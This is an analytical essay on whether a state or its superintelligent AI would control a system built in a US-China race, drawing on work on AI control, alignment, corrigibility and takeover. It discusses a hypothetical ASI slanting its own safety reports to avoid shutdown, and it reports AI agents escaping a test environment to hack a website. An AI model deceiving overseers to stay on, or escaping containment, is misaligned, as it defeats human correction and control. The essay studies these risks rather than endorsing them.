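# Who would control a superintelligent AI built in a race between states: the state or the AI

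## The question and where the race stands

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Politicians, company executives and security analysts, mostly in the United States, urge their governments to make sure their own country builds it before a rival does. They usually assume that whichever state builds ASI will control it, which is open to doubt. If a state wins the race, will the state or the AI be in control?

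In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three ways a race could go wrong for a country that enters it. The country could lose, the race could start a war, or the country could win and then fail to control what it had built. Strategists know the first two dangers from earlier arms races. International relations are anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a large enough lead in AI could place itself above the others, but if the superintelligence escapes human control, they write, "it might itself become the hierarch".

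People who have considered the question give four answers. Some hold that the state stays in control, because it can own, guard and direct an AI system as it does other strategic technologies. Others expect the AI system to take control from its builder, because people could not overrule something so much more capable than themselves. A third group worries more that a few executives or officials could use an obedient superintelligent AI to gain power over everyone else. A fourth doubts that anyone would seize control, and expects governments to hand decisions to AI systems gradually until people can no longer control what happens. These outcomes can also follow one another, since a small group might take over a country and later lose control of its AI.

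### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be well beyond that. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened a great deal since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few argue that it is already here.

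The step from AGI to ASI might be quick if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. An AI system that can do the work of an AI researcher helps to build a better one, which does the same work faster, and the cycle repeats. The cycle could extend to the design of chips and the factories that make them. Developers could also run many copies of such a system. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the leading companies believe the most extreme version of this, that a million copies could make a decade's progress overnight. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do.

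An intelligence explosion is the main reason anyone thinks a few months' lead could matter so much. It might turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed states. The China analyst Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wang mentions two ways ASI might provide such an advantage, by giving its owner cyber weapons that cripple an enemy's military command or by improving itself until the owner's scientific lead became insurmountable. He doubts either would happen fast enough to shut China out.

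In a national project, a state runs, funds or directs an effort to build ASI, either in its own laboratories or through companies.

### Who is building it

Companies are building the most advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two "barely controlled" races, one between the United States and China and the other between roughly five companies, though he says the number could be as low as two or as high as a dozen. In 2025 TIME put the yearly data-centre spending of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at the price of a dozen Manhattan Projects in today's dollars. A year later, Ferguson wrote of up to $9 trillion in capital spending over the next five years. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models trailed the American frontier by several months or more.

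The best-known proposal for a state project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security side of economic relations with China. In November 2024 the Commission made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, its top recommendation was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to obtain AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat human abilities in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to what others call superintelligence.

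The plan would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, and the Pentagon would help give the project priority. Anna Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but offered no specific investment strategy. So even though the Commission took the Manhattan Project as its model, it wanted companies to build the AI with state funding.

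The Commission's emphasis has since shifted. In 2025 it called for a sweeping national effort on quantum technology and mentioned AI alongside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In March 2026 the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but focused on factories. It argued that Chinese firms deploy cheap open models across industry and collect data as they go, so American controls on training chips may not stop them from gaining an advantage. The Commission's latest annual report came out on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI would require security assessments for Chinese models in sensitive uses and make chip exporters prove that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. That summary does not mention an AGI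 programme. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still cited the 2024 proposal as a recommendation, not as something under way.

In the United States, companies build the frontier AI systems. The government's nearest equivalent to a state AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Department of Energy's laboratories, supercomputers and data. Its purpose is not to build ASI, although Pippa Malmgren's *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (2026) compares it to the atomic bomb programme. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 he ran classified exercises in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. The federal centre that tests advanced models had a budget of $10 million when Ferguson was writing in June 2026, less than one senior researcher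 at a top laboratory can earn. By then, Washington had begun asking companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review before release.

The Chinese state is more openly involved, but with a different aim. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, rather than AGI. The 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative both serve that aim. The army and the security services also want AI, as they do in other countries. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Still, no single state laboratory builds China's AI. David Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes the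 competition between developers inside China as brutal.

No publicly known programme is clearly a national project, though there may be secret ones. American companies aim at superintelligence, but mostly with private money and under their own direction. The Chinese government supplies direction and money, but by most accounts for something other than ASI. One could fairly object that "funds" is a low bar, which a state meets by putting capital into a developer that itself wants to build ASI. On this reading, China comes closer than the United States does. But a government that pays for part of a company's research is still far from deciding what to build, when to test it and whether to switch it on.

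### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The usual case for an American race to ASI depends on China racing too. In "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that it is. He calls the story that China is racing the United States to ASI and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, and others may be inflating the threat.

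Rendall and colleagues add that the nuclear arms race brought secrecy and tight controls on technology, and they see nothing on that scale in AI. China does not obviously talk or behave, "at any rate in public", like a country trying to reach ASI first. Much of the lobbying on the subject comes from the technology industry, which gains when Washington fears China. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some leading American models at a much lower reported cost in January 2025, TIME reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House the American lead was narrowing and asked it to cut regulation. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it were racing China for world dominance.

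The fact that lobbyists profit from a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The lack of visible secrecy is also weak evidence, since a well-hidden programme would look the same from outside. The open release of Chinese models seems to be stronger evidence, because a state that hoped to reach ASI alone would have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their best work. The House Homeland Security Committee, which is very wary of China, reads the practice as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. That is a serious charge, but it describes competition for customers rather than a race to ASI. Even the USCC now holds that the two countries are following "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won".

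There are, however, signs of Chinese interest in superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, presented a roadmap to ASI at the company's annual cloud conference. He described AGI as a starting point and a self-improving system that surpasses humans as the goal. The following month, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, in an article that Rendall and colleagues cite as a counterpoint. A company's roadmap is not state policy. But in the United States, too, it is companies that have made superintelligence their goal, so anyone who counts OpenAI's ambitions as part of an American race should count Alibaba's as part of a Chinese one.

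It is also hard to distinguish what Beijing wants to do from what it is able to do. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), both the constraints on the industry and the government's priorities push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. A country short of advanced chips would favour cheap models and wide adoption even if its leaders wanted ASI, so China's present conduct may be weak evidence of what it would do with more chips.

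On the public evidence, the sceptics are probably right that ASI is not the Chinese government's goal today. How long that will last is much less certain, and depends partly on American behaviour. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, told TIME in 2025 that most of the Trump administration thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. By December 2026, according to the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), AI that improves itself was central to the American debate over technology controls on China, which Chinese officials can follow.

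### The Manhattan Project comparison

Writers have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Rebecca Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

The comparison with the atomic bomb project partly fits. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would get there first, and the same kind of fear drives the argument for racing to ASI. The scientists of the time also could not at first rule out a catastrophe, since some wondered whether the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A less comfortable similarity is that the Americans spent years racing a rival that had more or less dropped out. Germany had scaled back its bomb effort in 1942,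 but Allied investigators established only in late 1944 that it was nowhere near a weapon.

It is harder to say whether being first was an advantage. Roggeveen points out in the Lowy Institute article that the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. In the Cold War, coming second or even fourth seems to have mattered much less. The comparison therefore supports a race only if one thinks that the United States and China are already in a struggle like the one in 1942, or that ASI would be a far greater weapon than the bomb.

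Other parts of the comparison fit badly. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project and the government owned what it produced, whereas companies own today's frontier systems. Gibbons points out that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, while company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic decide whether to release a powerful AI model. The bomb was also never released to the public, as AI models have been. The physicists at Los Alamos knew what success would look like and confirmed it with a test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Developers have no such test for ASI, and governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may honestly disagree about who is ahead.

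The chief difference for control is that a bomb has no goals and does not act by itself, though it can go off by accident or be stolen. During the Cold War the United States fitted warheads with permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use, and even shared information about them with the Soviet Union. Those devices only had to stop people, whereas an ASI might try to get around its own controls. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would have a strong incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would thwart almost any aim it had. They call it uncertain whether its aims would clash with human ones, but a government that builds ASI would have to consider that possibility, which the officers who ran the Manhattan Project never had to do with the bomb.

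## What it means to control a superintelligent system

A president controls a nuclear warhead if it goes off on the president's order and at no other time. Control is harder to define for an ASI that drafts war plans, runs ministries and advises the president about its own safety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of losing control of AI never explain what control is, and proposes a definition.

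On one proposed definition, control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals" for short. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Someone who hopes to win the lottery doesn't control it, because no honest method wins reliably. The definition also excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen.

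Older definitions usually describe control over a thing. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 definition, in which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. Chin and colleagues start instead from what the controller wants out of the world. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. Similarly, a state could command its ASI completely and still not get the security it built the ASI for. A state might also get what it wants without commanding the ASI's every move, as a shepherd with a dog moves a flock without directing each sheep.

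An entity, in this sense, is whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community, and a system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. The two can overlap. The United States government set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon, and parts of that government belonged to the system that did it, along with up to 400,000 workers. A thermostat is only a system, because someone else chooses the temperature. An AI agent that chooses its own goals can also count as an entity, whether or not it is conscious. An ASI in a national project would therefore be part of the system the state uses to reach its goals and, quite possibly, an entity with goals of its own.

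Chin and colleagues also express the definition as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for pursuing it. The function's value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is likely to achieve it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control in general if it chooses only pairs whose value is "yes". It is in control of a particular goal g if f(g, s) is "yes" for at least one system s available to it. A government can therefore control one goal and not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

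### What control requires, and how governments lose it

On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; a wide enough range of responses; and subsystems whose goals fit its own. Governments have trouble with all four, with or without AI.

A deadlocked parliament still exists, but it can't set goals where it can't pass laws. Often the deadlock affects only one area of policy, though a government that loses a vote on its budget may fall. Being able to change goals matters as much as setting them. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that buys an AI system at great expense and later finds that it can't redirect it, or that doing so would cost too much. An administration might have the same problem with an ASI that its predecessor built. Chin and colleagues also warn that strategic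 goals are hard to prove wrong when someone sets them, and for a long time afterwards. Bad advice from an AI system would therefore be hardest to catch in grand strategy, where a government would most want a superintelligent adviser.

The control loop can fail at sensing, deciding or intervening. Sensing failed when police forces arrested the wrong people because of errors in facial recognition. Deciding can fail when someone with formal authority defers to a machine. In 2025 it emerged that an American major general, William Taylor, had consulted ChatGPT on decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. Consulting a machine is not the same as deferring to it, but a commander under time pressure may slip from one into the other. Intervention failed with France's Maginot Line, which arguably worked as designed where it stood, but the German army went round it through Belgium. Chin and colleagues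 also cite a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a good regulator must have a good model of whatever it regulates. The model need only include what matters for control, but for officials trying to regulate an ASI, even that could be a great deal.

Variety, a term from Ashby's work in the 1950s, means the range of responses a system has available. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Missile defences that can stop any one missile may not stop a thousand at once, and a government that faces voters every few years may lose touch with public opinion that changes constantly. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. Switzerland had its own planes, so it had the intrinsic variety (what a system can do) to respond, but it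 lacked the effective variety (what a system will do), which is the only kind that counts towards control.

The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Between 2013 and 2019, for example, the Dutch authorities used AI to flag welfare applicants as high-risk and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The government presumably wanted to catch cheats, but the system flagged people based on features such as nationality and income pattern.

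The same failure can have more than one explanation. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, so one could blame a lack of variety. But NASA had ignored warnings about the seal while Congress and the administration pressed it to fly more often, up to 24 times a year. Chin and colleagues suggest that the goal of launching quickly had come into conflict with that of launching safely. A government that believes it is in a race to ASI would be under much the same pressure.

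There is also a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep a subordinate's goals in line usually reduce what the subordinate can do. If a delivery company dictates every turn, for example, its drivers will be obedient but unable to get round a closed road. States want ASI because it could do things nobody else can, and each restriction gives up some of that ability. Chin and colleagues mention exceptions, where one party needs more freedom to serve the other well. Still, a state that expects its rival to restrict ASI less will be tempted to loosen its own rules.

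The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can only disturb a political system, never command it, and call control a collapsing fantasy. Yet they still recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, which seems very close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. This definition is so loose that anyone who misses a train has lost control, as Chin and colleagues accept. The phrase "loss of control" therefore conveys little unless one specifies which goal is out of reach and whether the loss is recoverable.

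### Controlling the AI, and being aligned with it

Aguirre is a physicist and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Control Inversion*, he asks the narrower question of whether people control the AI system itself, and argues that nobody will control a superintelligent one for long, if at all. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

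Aguirre sets five tests for what he calls meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), set limits on what it does (behavioural boundaries), overrule its decisions (decision override) and turn it off when necessary (emergency shutdown).

Aguirre's tests are stricter than anything Chin and colleagues require. Their paper says explicitly that people might keep control of what they care about without direct control over AI systems. That is plainly true of a chatbot in a tax office, since officials can work around it. It is much less clear for an ASI that a government depends on for defence, intelligence and administration. Such a government could change its own goals only by changing the ASI's goals, and could notice mistakes only if it understood what the ASI was doing. So for a superintelligent system the two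 accounts probably have much the same requirements, and a state that fails Aguirre's tests will eventually stop getting what it wants, unless the system's goals happen to match its own.

That last condition is alignment, which Aguirre says people often confuse with control. An AI system is aligned with someone if it aims at what that person wants. It is under someone's control if that person can direct, correct, limit and stop it, whatever it aims at. For example, a loyal general whom nobody can dismiss is aligned with the government but not under its control. The reverse is true of a disloyal general whom the government can dismiss at any moment. Governments prefer to have both alignment and control, but they have not relied on loyalty for their most dangerous weapons. Aguirre notes that they have gone to enormous lengths to build systems to control those weapons.

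A state has reason to care about control even if its ASI is aligned. Suppose the ASI keeps the country safe and rich, as its government wishes, and would do so whatever the government ordered. By the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the government would not control this outcome, because it would be a foregone conclusion. Some people would accept that arrangement. But if the government changed its mind, an election replaced it, or the ASI turned out to have misunderstood what people wanted, alignment with the government's earlier wishes would not help. The state would need a way to correct the system.

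Calling an AI system "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes count. The system may be loyal to its user, its developer, the head of state or its own idea of the public good, and these can conflict. A promise that a national superintelligent AI will be aligned means little to citizens unless they know who or what it will be aligned with.

### Losing control without the AI gaining it

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI can disrupt the things people depend on even if no AI system ends up able to achieve much. For example, courts that have to sift through floods of AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to establish facts, and nobody else acquires that ability. People who argue about whether the state or the AI would win tend to overlook this possibility, because they assume that control is a fixed quantity and that the AI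 must gain whatever the state loses.

In their best example for states, a government uses AI to monitor its border with a neighbour it distrusts, and the system starts to make too many errors. Feeling that it has lost control, the government sends troops to guard the border during repairs. The neighbour takes this as an act of aggression and responds in kind. The two countries may end up in a war that neither wanted, set off by an AI system that has no aims in the matter and gains nothing. The first failure was modest and engineers could have repaired it, but the government lost far more by reacting as it did.

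There are therefore three outcomes to distinguish. The state may control the AI. The state may lose control without the AI gaining it, as in the border case. Or the AI may control the state, meaning that it reliably achieves its aims and officials can't stop it. The second outcome gets the least attention in discussions of a race, perhaps because it has no winner. It also requires the least capable AI, since a faulty system in a critical role is enough to cause it.

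In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that "the AI controls the state" could mean. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, mostly assumes that AI systems acquire great power and asks what people would then lose.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. This isn't always bad, since a good basketball coach has power over a team that has consented to it. Power can be illegitimate because, for instance, whoever holds it can ignore the interests of the people under it. Domination is potential when an AI system could coerce a government but doesn't, and active when it does. Bales thinks potential domination would be fairly likely if AI systems became capable and numerous enough and ran crucial military and economic systems, but considers active domination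 a more open question.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build good lives, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Either can happen without the other. People might live comfortably but have no say in anything important, or they might be unable to feed themselves under a government that still made every decision. Disenfranchisement here applies to humanity as a whole, so if one dictator still steered civilisation with the help of an obedient ASI, humanity would not be disenfranchised, even though nearly every human being would be powerless.

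The border war is, or could become, a case of incapacitation without domination. Warnings that a state will "lose control to AI" can refer to different losses, which call for different evidence. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

### The president and the off switch

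Suppose a president can legally shut down her country's ASI at any time, and the off switch works. She is not a computer scientist, so she asks for regular assessments of whether to shut it down. Every assessment comes from the ASI, either directly or through officials who rely on it to write theirs.

The president passes Aguirre's shutdown test, at least on paper. She can override any decision she hears about, but she hears only about those the system reports. She can order it to change its goals or respect new limits, but she must rely on the system to tell her whether it has done so. She fails the comprehensibility test outright because she understands the system only through its own account of itself. That failure undermines the other four tests. For example, an emergency shutdown is not much use to her if she can't recognise an emergency. Liu and Xu (2025) argue that meaningful human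 control requires understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility that others can trace, as well as the right to operate a system. The president has the right to operate the system and can shut it down, and voters would know she was responsible, but she lacks the understanding.

The four requirements of Chin and colleagues show more exactly where the president's control fails. She can set goals, decide and intervene, but her sensing depends entirely on the system she is supposed to watch. This also limits her variety of responses, because she can switch the ASI off but never will if its reports always reassure her. Everything depends on the ASI's alignment, which she has no means of checking.

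The president can turn the ASI off by pressing a switch, and people who cite an off switch as proof of control usually have this ability in mind. But a state would care about the ASI being off whenever it is dangerous, and the president controls that only if the ASI reports accurately on its own dangers.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a proposal called corrigibility, which requires an AI system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A superintelligent AI that would obey any shutdown order, but wrote its reports so that its overseer never gave one, would not be corrigible. "Inappropriately" is hard to define, because every adviser influences the person they advise, and an honest report that the system is safe influences the president as much as a dishonest one.

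Leaders have always relied on the organizations they control for information about those organizations. Presidents learn what their intelligence agencies do mostly from those agencies, but a suspicious president can also ask the agency's rivals, inspectors and disgruntled employees. Checking an ASI would similarly require assessors who don't rely on it and who understand it well enough to detect when it misleads them. That seems achievable with a weak AI system. But the further the system's abilities exceed those of its assessors, the less their independence helps, and if they use a second AI system, someone has to assess that one too.

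The example is troubling because all three outcomes would look the same to the president. If the ASI reports accurately and obeys, she is in control, though by luck. If it reports in good faith but is wrong about itself, she has lost control and the ASI hasn't gained it. If it slants its reports to stay switched on, it controls her on the decision that matters most. In Bales's terms, this is active domination, but it would not by itself be disenfranchisement. Bales notes that AI systems might steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and want, and classes that as a separate problem that raises similar issues.

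### Who in the state, and at what level

So far the president has stood in for the state, which is a simplification. A state contains a legislature, courts, armed forces, ministries and agencies, and these institutions and the people in them all set their own goals. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The president might be unable to tell whether the ASI is safe, while an engineer with access to its internal records knows. In that case someone in the country may control the system, but that person isn't the president and may not be anyone the voters chose.

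The arrangement that the US-China commission proposed in 2024, in which public money would fund private builders, would add another layer of control. The government could control the AI only if it could control the company and the company could control the AI. Economists and political scientists call the difficulty of controlling the company a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests. A contract might give the government every right it wanted over the AI but leave the company's staff as the only people able to exercise those rights.

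Levels matter because losing control at one need not mean losing it at another. A delivery company that loses a truck can send a second one, and a ministry that doesn't know how its AI system schedules trains still controls the railway if the trains run and it can change the timetable. A government could also keep control at the lower level while losing it at the higher one. If it gradually hands over its work, officials may still approve thousands of small decisions a day, each of them sensible, while nobody sets the country's direction any more.

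Control can also shift between people within a country without any AI taking it. In a democracy, voters keep a government's goals roughly in line with their own by limiting what it can do without losing office. Chin and colleagues warn that rulers with better access to AI than their citizens could reverse this by limiting what the citizens can do. Whether a loss of control is bad depends partly on who loses it, and Bales remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society is a different matter from a democracy losing it. Aguirre's five tests do not cover this difference. If a president used an ASI to cancel the next election, it would still pass all five as long as she understood it, could redirect, limit and overrule it, and could switch it off whenever she liked.

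## The view that the state that builds it stays in control

The more careful advocates of racing to ASI accept that it might escape control. They think a state far enough ahead can prevent this, and that a state that falls behind will have no say in the matter. Their argument has five steps. ASI will give its owner decisive power. Somebody is going to build it. If an authoritarian state built it first, that state could set up a tyranny nobody could overthrow. Getting an ASI to do what its builders want is a hard engineering problem, but people can solve it. Finally, only a country with a long lead can slow down to solve it.

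The fullest version of this argument is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a report by a former OpenAI employee. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, names it and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as the two essays that did most to spread the case for racing in 2024.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead

The report's chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts with military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or more could give as large an advantage as American technology did against Iraq in 1991.

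Aschenbrenner then argued that the United States couldn't take such a lead for granted. When he wrote, Chinese models were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected the Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI would mean for its power. He thought China could outbuild the United States, because electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also judged security at American laboratories so weak that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even the finished model. He wasn't certain that China would race, but he thought the United States should plan as if it would.

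Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with an ASI would not have to fear coups and uprisings, as past dictators did, because robot soldiers and police would never refuse an order. He says his worry goes beyond the claim that American values are better. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes, and a permanent dictatorship would prevent that.

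None of this would help the winner if its ASI disobeyed. Aschenbrenner calls reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to work on safety and still be about eighteen months ahead. It could also move much of its computing power from making its systems more capable to aligning them. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" parts of the lead. A country only two months ahead would not have that time, and he thinks it would almost certainly rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of its rival.

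*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports him on the value of time. It argues that even if AI systems came to do most of the alignment research, it would still matter how much time they had.

The United States could use whatever remained of its lead to set terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner proposes that it offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on its spread. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they joined a regime that American military power ultimately backed.

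He thinks hoping for a treaty any earlier is unrealistic. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained a cheat very little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a cheat could gain everything, and the temptation would be too great for any agreement to hold.

On this argument, a state stays in control of its ASI only if it gets a long lead, keeps it, uses enough of it for safety work and finds a solution in that time, and it could fail at any of these steps.

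### How Amodei and Altman changed their positions

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei recommended an "entente strategy". As Mateusz describes it, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, including "robust military superiority", and then share the benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Aschenbrenner's deal combines threat and reward in much the same way.

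Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation could slow American industry enough for China or somebody else to make faster progress. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, he described a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one.

At the start of 2026, Amodei saw little prospect of slowing AI development. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. By June, his company, Anthropic, was saying that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same week, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the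 rules. In late July, Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Then, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

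Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. That is close to the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted, though Amodei hoped to get the time by agreement.

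Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman posted that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is another competitor, agreed too.

Amodei had changed his mind about speed but not about who should be ahead. In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and China's commerce ministry attacked it (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He believed that companies could build AI safely and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to think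 otherwise. In December he said he would back a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

Critics suspected Amodei of protecting his company, Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. An agreement that slows everyone equally does suit whoever is ahead. But according to the lead argument, the leader is also the one who can slow down without falling behind, so a sincere leader and a self-interested one might well make the same proposal.

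### Trump's reply

President Trump played down the need for a slowdown the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI ...". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted that the government could put guardrails in place, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen". Later that day he denied that he was minimising the risks and said that AI would do far more good than bad. The article also paraphrases him as saying that winning would help address the risks, but does not quote him explaining how.

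If the paraphrase is accurate, Trump agrees with Aschenbrenner that victory and safety go together. But Aschenbrenner thinks a lead makes AI safer mainly because the leader can give some of it up, and Trump spoke only of keeping it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", so that AI "doesn't run away", but he warned that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Neither Trump nor Johnson said what should happen if a guardrail reduced the United States' lead.

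### Whether the lead would last

Rendall and colleagues object that it isn't clear how Aschenbrenner's plan would work. For one thing, the lead has to last long enough for the state to use it, and they note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Aschenbrenner worried about theft as much as his critics do. If China stole a model that could do AI research, he wrote, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might reach superintelligence first by taking less care. Theft would hurt a cautious leader most, because the thief would get the leader's capabilities without having to copy its pauses. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories locked down quickly for this reason. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response he expected. If Kyle Chan is right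 to estimate the American lead at several months or more, it may already be well short of two years.

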